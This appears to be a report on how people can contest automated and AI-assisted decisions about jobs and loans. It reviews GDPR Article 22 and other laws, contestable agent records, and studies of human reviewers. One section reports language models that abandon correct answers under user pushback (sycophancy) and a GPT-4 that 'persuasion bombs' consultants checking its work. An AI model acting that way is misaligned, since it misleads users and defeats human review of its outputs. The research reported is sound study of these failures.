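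The authority is right that a model's account of itself is poor evidence of how it works, but generated reasons can have another use if a person adopts them. *Potentials and challenges of large language models (LLMs)* argues that public bodies can in some circumstances meet their duty to give reasons for decisions with text from a language model, and stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. In Henin and Le Métayer's terms, the text then serves as a justification rather than an explanation. If an official has checked the reasons against the file and is prepared to defend them, a claimant can argue with her about whether they support the decision. How the model came to write them matters less, although it still matters if the official would have decided differently without the draft.

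### Asking the model to reconsider

A recruiter who doubts the assessment might type, "Are you sure she has no planning qualification?" The reply is weak evidence either way, although asking is easy and feels like a challenge.

Language models often change their answers when users contest them. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mathematical and medical questions and then contradicted the answers. The rebuttals supported the right answer when the model was wrong and a wrong answer when it was right. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58% of cases. The change led to a correct answer in 43.5% of cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 14.7%. These are percentages of all challenges, so the models must have abandoned more than 14.7% of their correct answers. Rebuttals that included citations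 supporting a wrong answer were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct one.

Randazzo and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to check its work. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, report that the more the consultants checked facts, exposed flaws or pushed back, the harder the model argued for its earlier answer. Its replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes overwhelmed the user with unrequested data and analysis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Ferrazzi and Smith say the study included 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says it included 244.

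The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation, and a student might have defended the same position against a professor. The objection is fair, but the consultants still had a problem, because they wanted to know whether the analysis was sound and the model gave them more reasons to accept it.

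The study is a warning about people who check a model's work by asking the same model. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, goes too far when concluding in an interview with MIT Sloan that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A recruiter can check the model's work by turning to page two of the CV, without having to persuade the model.

The two sets of results can be reconciled by looking at the tasks. *SycEval* used questions with known answers and supplied a specific alternative, which gave the model something to agree with. The consultants were checking an open-ended recommendation, where a model can always produce another argument. In both settings, it is useful to measure how much more often a model retracts wrong answers than right ones.

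Suppose the retailer has 100 assessments, 20 of which contain an error, and the recruiter challenges each one by asking "Are you sure?" The model retracts 16 of the 20 bad assessments and 48 of the 80 good ones. It has caught 80% of the errors, but only 16 of its 64 retractions, or 25%, are justified. Since 20% of the assessments were wrong to begin with, the recruiter learns very little from a retraction and still has to open the CVs.

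A challenge can be more useful if it makes the model point to something the person making it can check. For example, asking the model to "Quote the line of the CV that lists her qualifications, with its page number" might reveal that it has only one page. The CV itself would then be the evidence, whether or not the model agreed with the challenge.

### Keeping a record that somebody can challenge

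The best time to preserve this evidence is when the model writes the text. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a way to do so. Akhtar works for the database company MongoDB and Freeman for Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. Their paper deals with metadata, the labels that other software uses to interpret data. If an AI agent labels a temperature sensor wrongly, a monitoring system may diagnose a fault that doesn't exist and send out a technician. If somebody corrects the label by email, the agent never receives the correction and may repeat the mistake.

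They want every proposal to cite its evidence and be open to challenge before it takes effect. Nobody should be able to erase the history, and a single query should retrieve all of it. Their main example of a record is a fictional warranty claim for an air handler, in which the agents propose "sensor drift" as the cause of a fault. The last column below applies the same items to Joan.

| Item | Warranty claim | Joan's assessment |
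|---|---|---|
| Source | The claim, sensor readings, technician's note and service bulletin, in the versions the agents used | The text extracted from her CV, with page numbers |
| Model version | The model behind each argument | The model that wrote the assessment |
| Prompt | The version of the instructions | The recruiter's request and the job criteria |
| Proposal | "Sensor drift", with arguments for and against | "No formal planning qualification" |
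| Human edit | The reviewer rejects one argument and adds another | The recruiter deletes the sentence |
| Reason | The bulletin does not cover this serial number | The certificate is on page two |
| Reviewer | The person who authorised the final label | The recruiter |

To turn arguments into a decision, the system gives each one a base score between 0 and 1 and then adjusts it for the arguments that support or attack it:

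new strength = sig(base score + 0.3 × supporters' strengths − 0.3 × attackers' strengths)

Here sig(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fault code in the warranty claim has a base score of 0.70. Two supporting arguments have scores of 0.65 and 0.80, and two attacking ones have 0.75 each. The first adjustment gives sig(0.70 + 0.435 − 0.45) = 0.665. The system repeats this adjustment ten times for all the arguments at once. For each possible cause, it then adds up the strengths of the arguments for it and subtracts the strengths of those against it.

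Sensor drift initially scores 0.907 as the explanation for the fault, against 0.839 for a loose damper linkage. The reviewer notices that the bulletin about sensor drift covers other serial numbers, so she rejects the argument based on it. She also adds the technician's observation that replacing the sensor did not fix the fault. The score for sensor drift falls to −1.016, leaving the linkage as the higher-scoring explanation. An auditor can repeat the calculation from the stored arguments without rerunning a language model, which could give a different answer each time.

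The arithmetic makes the decision reproducible but not necessarily right. In the working program, the agent that writes an argument also sets that argument's base score. With nothing for or against it, an argument with a base score of 0 still ends up with a strength of 0.5, while one with a perfect score reaches only 0.73, so the number of arguments can matter more than their quality. Two of the arguments for sensor drift come from the same claim record, and an agent could inflate a total by splitting one piece of evidence into several arguments. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge these problems and don't claim that their formula is better than the alternatives.

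The open-source program implements only part of the proposal. It labels sensors at an invented site with 247 data points, 18 of them ambiguous, and runs the full process on one. Here, the abbreviation "DISCH" suggests discharge air, but the manual places the sensor in a mixed-air chamber. The two labels start with almost equal scores, 0.045 and 0.044. The program displays these as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could easily mistake for high confidence in both. After the reviewer rejects one argument and adds another, the score for mixed air rises to 1.758 and that label wins.

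The warranty system exists only as a worked example with a script for the arithmetic. The program also does not meet the requirement to keep every edit, because a second edit to an argument overwrites the first. Nobody has measured whether the process reduces errors or how much time it takes.

The proposal gives staff the right to challenge, so Joan would benefit only if the retailer let her see the record. If it did, she could find the missing page in the first row. The record would also help with copied text, provided the sentence in her file carried the identifier of the assessment it came from. Akhtar and Freeman suggest that when a reviewer withdraws a decision, the system should flag for review any later decisions that used it as a precedent. The retailer could flag Joan's second application in the same way.

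## What the law requires organisations to provide

Until now, Joan's chances have depended mostly on the retailer's goodwill. A law can instead require organisations to tell people about the software (notice), explain their decisions (reasons), have a person review them (human review) or correct wrong ones (remedy). Few laws impose all four duties, and most cover only certain decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | Notice and reasons | Human review | Applies from |
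|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Notice in advance; the logic involved on request | On request, with a right to contest | 25 May 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms' restrictions on users' content and accounts | Reasons with each restriction | Software alone may not decide complaints | 17 February 2024 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | On request, with a right to contest | 5 February 2026 |
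| EU Platform Work Directive | About platform workers, if an automated system takes or supports the decision | Both, in writing for the most serious decisions | On request, with a reply within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Significant, if technology replaces or substantially replaces a person | Notice before use; logic and output on request | An appeal, if the business offers one in place of an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
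| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential, if automated output materially influences them | Notice; reasons after an adverse decision | "To the extent commercially reasonable" | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Based on high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Notice; an explanation on request | Staff must oversee the system, but individuals have no right to a review | 2 December 2027 |

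The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. They now apply from December 2027 for recruitment and credit software, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that the European Parliament and the member states had both settled on those dates by April.

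Colorado and Connecticut passed acts in 2026. Colorado's act replaces a broader AI law from 2024, but the state has only proposed the detailed rules, and a court order limits enforcement.

### Which decisions count

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

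Putting a person between the software and the decision does not by itself avoid Article 22. The 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities require oversight that is more than a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 therefore still applies when a recruiter merely clicks "reject" on a list of candidates the software has scored red.

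In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a bank then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. Under that reading, only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, and it couldn't give one because SCHUFA held the information.

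"Draws strongly" is open to interpretation. In *SCHUFA*, the national court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. It is less clear whether the test would be met if loan officers departed from the score one time in five.

The word "solely" also means that real human involvement can leave people with fewer rights. Suppose a recruiter spends ten minutes on an application and reads everything on her screen, but makes an honest mistake because the software dropped a page. The decision is not solely automated, so the applicant has no right to contest it under Article 22, but would have had that right if the recruiter had left the decision to the software.

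Other legislators have tried weaker tests. The test in California's SB 947, a 2026 bill on the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, is whether an employer primarily relies on the output. This covers more decisions than a "solely" test, but somebody has to measure reliance. An employer might base 40% of each final mark on software and 60% on an interview with a manager, and interview only people whom the software scores above 60. On paper, that employer relies primarily on its managers, even though the software alone determines the outcome for everyone it scores below 60.

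The Platform Work Directive covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. The AI Act's duty to notify people also applies to systems that only assist with a decision. The drawback of such broad wording is that organisations must explain many decisions that the software hardly affected.

### Notice

The GDPR requires an organisation to disclose solely automated decision-making when it collects a person's data. California requires an organisation to give people a notice before it uses automated decision-making technology. The notice must describe the technology's purpose, how it works and what rights people have.

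These duties depend on the organisation classifying its own decisions correctly. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved in its decisions will not send a notice, and applicants who get no notice are unlikely to dispute the classification. Some of the employers the ICO contacted seem to have made this mistake. The AI Act should reduce the problem for recruitment and credit, because from December 2027 an organisation will have to notify people even when the system only assists with a decision.

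EU governments have also considered exempting organisations from some information duties where the risk is low and people probably already have the information. Their draft of 21 May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) withholds this exemption from organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22, so applicants would not lose their notice through this change.

### Reasons

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula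 would not meet this requirement, though telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

Colin's bank could try to satisfy this ruling with its letter about earning £3,000 more, which doesn't reveal the mistake in his file. But Article 15 also entitles him to a copy of his personal data, which would include the income the bank recorded. This copy is often more useful to a challenger than the explanation. Applicants are entitled to it even if a person took the decision, because the right isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions.

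The ruling also requires an organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. California's rules, by contrast, let a business leave trade secrets out of its explanation without prior approval.

Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers both AI-assisted and fully automated decisions, provided the system is on the act's high-risk list and the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not include a right to have the decision changed. The Dutch draft guidance discussed earlier suggests that organisations using language models may struggle to give such explanations.

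Platforms have to provide more than other organisations. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons without being asked. The statement has to include the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated means, and the ways to object. The Platform Work Directive requires a written statement by the day a suspension or termination takes effect. By contrast, an organisation has a month to answer a request under the GDPR and can extend this by two months for complex requests, so an employer will often have filled the job before it has to answer.

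In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an amendment that could make the right to a copy harder to use. It would let organisations refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A rejected applicant who asks for her file to get a job interview arguably has such a purpose. The member states rewrote the proposal, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that under their October position, the organisation must demonstrate an abusive intention. One example is a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. According to its *Assessment of the first draft*, the digital rights network EDRi still wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive, which would help people who don't yet know which mistake they are looking for.

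### Human review and the opt-out

California has the most exact definition of human involvement. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

If any part is missing, the technology counts as having substantially replaced the person. The second part matters most, because a recruiter who sees only a score has nothing else to analyse, however senior or well trained she is. The rule doesn't set a minimum time, so a business could still claim that a 20-second look at a CV was a review. The rule also doesn't help when the "other information" is wrong in the same way as the score, for example because the software extracted both from one incomplete file.

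The UK act's test of "meaningful human involvement" is shorter, but it also requires the organisation to consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation, so they could make the test stricter or looser without a new act.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties may prevent errors, but they don't entitle a rejected applicant to ask one of those people to review her case.

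California gives people a right to opt out of the use of automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider any information the person submits, and the business must explain how to appeal.

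Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal because it takes less staff time. If 250 of the retailer's 400 applicants are on the red list, spending five minutes on each would take nearly 21 hours. Ten appeals at half an hour each would take five hours. An appeal also lets people wait until they have seen a bad result. But it helps only those who bring one, so it misses people who would have opted out but would never complain.

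The rules also make an exception for hiring. A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. It is strange that applicants have weaker protection than borrowers. The defence is that employers test applicants all the time without offering an alternative, and that a large employer might otherwise have to run two selection procedures at once.

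### Remedy

The GDPR lets people contest a decision but does not say when the organisation must reverse it, so an organisation can review a wrong decision and still confirm it. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires a platform to reverse its decision if a complaint gives sufficient grounds for thinking the decision unfounded, and gives users at least six months to complain. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

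The strongest remedy is in the Platform Work Directive. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or offer compensation if it cannot be corrected. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, such as changing the automated system or no longer using it. The duty therefore combines case-level and system-level control. The directive applies to couriers and drivers who work through apps, and would not cover the retailer's warehouse planners.

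Colorado's duty to offer human review applies "to the extent commercially reasonable". A careful review would cost Colin's bank more than it expects to earn from his loan, so the bank could call the review commercially unreasonable, even if Colin is right and badly needs the money. Nothing in the phrase requires the bank to count his loss. The limit is reasonable for a landlord with two flats, who cannot run an appeals department. But a fixed exemption for small organisations would protect that landlord without giving large organisations a reason to refuse the most expensive reviews. Colorado could also specify in its final rules which costs count.

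Colin could not ask a court to interpret the phrase, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act. California's privacy law allows private lawsuits over data breaches but not over these decisions. Businesses argue that private suits reward lawyers for finding technical violations and push firms into settling weak claims. A regulator can concentrate on serious cases and give firms time to fix their mistakes. But an individual's right then depends on whether a public agency has the staff and the will to act, and New York City has enforced its Local Law 144 poorly.

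People in these states can still sue under other laws, as applicants have done against Workday and Eightfold. But they have to allege discrimination or a breach of credit-reporting law, and an organisation that skips a page may have done neither. Under the GDPR and UK law, a person can complain to the regulator, go to court and claim compensation for damage. Since June 2026 the UK act has also required organisations to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and tell the person the outcome. Few people will sue over one job application, so the threat of being sued probably influences organisations more than actual lawsuits do.

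### Joan under three regimes

In an EU country, Joan has a strong case. The recruiter rejected everyone on the red list, so the rejection was based solely on automated processing. Unless an exception applies, the retailer should not have made the decision this way. Joan had not consented, and the retailer could hardly call automation necessary for only 400 applications. Even if automation was necessary, the retailer should have told her about the software, and she can demand human intervention and contest the result. A copy of her data should show that the software extracted only one page.

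In the UK, the same rejection counts as solely automated under the ICO's guidance, but the retailer no longer needs one of the three exceptions. Since February 2026, organisations may make most solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The retailer must give Joan information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Its standard letter doesn't meet these requirements. UK law therefore allows the retailer to make a decision that EU law forbids, but Joan's rights after the decision are much the same under both.

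From January 2027, if the retailer is large enough for California's privacy law to apply, the recruiter's glance fails the second part of the test. Joan should get a notice before the retailer uses the software, and she can ask for her score and how the retailer used it. She may still have no right to a review, because the retailer will rely on the hiring exception. She could reply that software that skips pages doesn't work for its purpose, but she would first have to know about the missing page, and she could take that argument only to a regulator.

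Suppose the recruiter had weighed the extracted text properly and rejected Joan in good faith. Joan would lose the right to contest in the EU and the UK, and California's rules would not apply. In all three places, she could still get a copy of her data and ask for a correction under more general privacy rights. If she lived in the EU, she would also be entitled to notice and an explanation under the AI Act from December 2027. None of these rights would require the retailer to reconsider her application.

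### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The Commission set out to change the argument about necessity that helps Joan in the EU. Article 22 permits an automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract. Read strictly, this exception would almost never apply, because an organisation could have people make nearly any decision if it hired enough staff. Under the slightly looser 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist, but a firm with 400, or even 4,000, could not be sure whether the exception applied.

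On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have rewritten Article 22 to list when a decision "may be based solely on automated processing". A contract would be one such case, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". According to the recital reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission's stated reason was legal certainty. Under the same recital, an organisation should use the least intrusive automated method when several work equally well.

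The business case for changing Article 22 is easy to understand. Many customers want small loans approved in seconds, and a lender offering this service would like to know in advance that it is legal. Checking each loan by hand adds cost and delay, and may not improve the decisions. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission pitched the whole package as saving €5 billion by 2029. That figure also covers cookies, data sharing and incident reporting, so it is a poor measure of the value of changing Article 22.

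EDRi (2026) argued that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. Human intervention might then become a formality. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objected to abandoning the general ban.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of the article, and the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision are in the third. Joan could still have challenged her rejection, but she could no longer have argued that the retailer should not have automated the decision. The critics are right to value that argument because it protects people who never complain.

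The member states at first rejected the change and deleted it in their draft of 20 February 2026, as the German article *Datenschutz-Reform* confirmed. EDRi welcomed the deletion. But several governments wanted some clarification, and a softer version returned within two months. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but moved the looser reading of "necessary" into a recital. Under the recital, an organisation would not have to show that only software could take the decision.

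A recital guides the interpretation of a law but isn't binding. In practice, the compromise may differ little from the Commission's version, because a court that followed the recital would no longer ask whether the retailer could have read 400 applications by hand. The retailer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract in some other sense, which the recital doesn't define. The compromise therefore gives businesses less certainty than they wanted and still weakens the protection that critics wanted to keep.

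The June draft left this wording unchanged. In the accompanying note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), the presidency acknowledged that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. Many governments had raised this, especially about cookies and the definition of personal data. The Commission has not estimated how many more decisions organisations would automate, or how many of those would be wrong.

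White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position may not include every compromise from June. For example, in June the presidency refused to add an article allowing organisations to use personal data for AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, but the October text includes one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The current wording on automated decisions is in the mandate itself, document ST 14756/26.

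The position is not law, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done by late October. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Paypers, relying on the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the current ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

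## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Many of these laws depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. To correct an error, a reviewer must suspect that an output is wrong, be able to reach a more accurate result than the software in that case, and have the authority to act. Joan's recruiter noticed nothing because she only skimmed the red list. Even if she had read the text the software extracted from Joan's CV, she would have found no certificate. If she had found the certificate in the original CV, she might still have needed a manager's approval to interview someone with a red score.

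Legal tests of human involvement mainly concern a reviewer's authority, competence and information. A reviewer can have all three and still miss a mistake, so how often reviewers catch errors has to be measured. Most of the research covers staff who see an output before a decision takes effect. Their task is harder than that of staff who handle complaints, because no complaint has pointed them to a possible error.

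### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the recruiter rejects Joan with her full CV one click away. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as would happen if the recruiter interviewed a "green" candidate without noticing that his forklift licence had expired.

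Incorrect AI outputs can mislead even specialists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. A recruiter who heard about Joan's missing page might start ignoring every score, including the correct ones.

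According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most studies of automation bias concern diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or identifying a disease, where a person could in principle find out the truth. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting. If that pattern holds, Joan should worry more about a recruiter who trusts the software too much, since her certificate is a fact that can be checked. Colin's loan officer, who relies on a forecast, may be too ready to ignore a good one.

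### What an acceptance rate reveals

An organisation can easily count how often its staff accept outputs. Suppose reviewers at four retailers each see 1,000 outputs and accept 950 of them. Every output is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct one creates a mistake.

| Retailer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Share of errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
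|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0 | 25% | 150 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 90 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50 | No errors to catch | 50 |

Reviewers at all four retailers accept 95% of outputs. Retailer A's reviewers are perfect, B's miss three quarters of the errors, and C's and D's do more harm than good. Nobody can tell these retailers apart without knowing which outputs were wrong.

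Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of correct outputs that she overrides. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, she corrects 30 mistakes in every 1,000 outputs. To reduce the total number of mistakes, she must override fewer than about 3.2% of the correct outputs. At 4%, she would create 38 new mistakes and leave the retailer worse off. More accurate software makes this condition harder to meet, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a retailer might reasonably hold several unnecessary interviews to avoid one wrong rejection.

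The same problem affects research. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. By that measure, a participant who agreed with many correct recommendations could look biased.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these policies make faulty systems look legitimate without bringing them under control.

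He starts from the premise that oversight protects the public only if the people doing it can tell bad outputs from good ones. One reply is that oversight has other purposes. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, links it to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing discrimination. Empathy does not replace error detection, however. A benefits claimant may well value having a person read her case, but she still loses her benefits if that person misses the error.

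Green argues from the available research that people cannot reliably catch errors in AI outputs. The evidence is now more mixed, and some child-protection workers have done much better than his argument would suggest. But his argument can still hold if reviewers catch some errors, because a government that makes review its main safeguard needs good reason to think its own reviewers will catch most serious ones. The success of another agency's staff is only weak evidence of that.

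Green thinks the promise of oversight gives people a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt controversial systems. For example, staff at a benefits office might make 800 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, while a new system would make 1,000. If staff overseeing the system corrected 150 of these without adding any of their own, 850 would remain. If the office would have bought the system anyway, oversight saves 150 people from a wrong decision. If it bought the system only because oversight made it seem safe, the result is 50 more wrong decisions than before. Green's argument about adoption therefore depends on what agencies would do without the promise of oversight, which is very hard to observe.

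Green also argues that oversight lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the employee who approved the output. That employee may have had little chance of catching the mistake. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), he says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A law could hold the agency responsible whatever its employee did, so this is more an objection to how governments assign blame than to review itself.

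Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan. This seems right even if people are better reviewers than he thinks, because their performance varies so much between settings.

### Experiments with biased advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three early experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits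 had just made them more alert. Because the experiments only compared algorithms with experts, they can't show whether people check either of them enough.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models, which could use gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" models could use neither attribute.

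The researchers then recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals, who each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair AI, and a third had the generic AI. Participants' pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Those with the generic AI read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time with either AI, even when the recommendation was strong. Choosing between the two applicants at random would have produced 50%. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice.

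Even so, the advice affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women instead. They also discriminated against Italians when they used the generic AI, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But a reviewer can reject a lot of advice and still be influenced by its bias, so frequent overrides do not prove that review is working.

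Researchers at the University of Washington found far more agreement with AI recommendations in another hiring experiment. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates in each of four rounds, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Names and affiliations on the CVs signalled race. *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives the number of participants as 528. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

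This result is less surprising given that four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow a biased recommendation without rejecting anyone who was visibly better. The bias lay in the pattern of recommendations, which a recruiter filling one vacancy at a time may never see. HCAMag reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal unconscious associations. That is a modest improvement, given that the test had just reminded them about bias.

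Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Adding a reviewer is therefore a good idea if the reviewer has useful information that the software lacks. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals had no such information, because the researchers deliberately gave them the same facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used.

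### Do explanations help reviewers?

An explanation can show a reviewer where to look for a mistake, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people rely more on incorrect recommendations. This happened both when the explanation listed the influential inputs and when a language model explained its recommendation in ordinary sentences.

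The Joint Research Centre's professionals also had explanations, which showed how much each of an applicant's details had raised or lowered the grade. Professionals using the generic AI could see a plus sign beside "Male" and a minus sign beside "Female", which was enough to detect discrimination, but they were no less likely to follow the advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

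Explanations may help more when they serve a narrower purpose. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions. Worledge and colleagues point to research suggesting that people rely less on wrong outputs if the explanation lets them check the answer against evidence. The page count in Joan's log would allow this check, because the recruiter could compare it with the CV in a few seconds.

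De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

### Reviewers who had other information

De-Arteaga and her colleagues had an unusual chance to study real reviewers because Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, admitted that its software had gone wrong. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether someone should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a score from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier contact with child-welfare services and the courts. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

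The county later found that the tool had received wrong inputs in some cases, often zeros where the records showed a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

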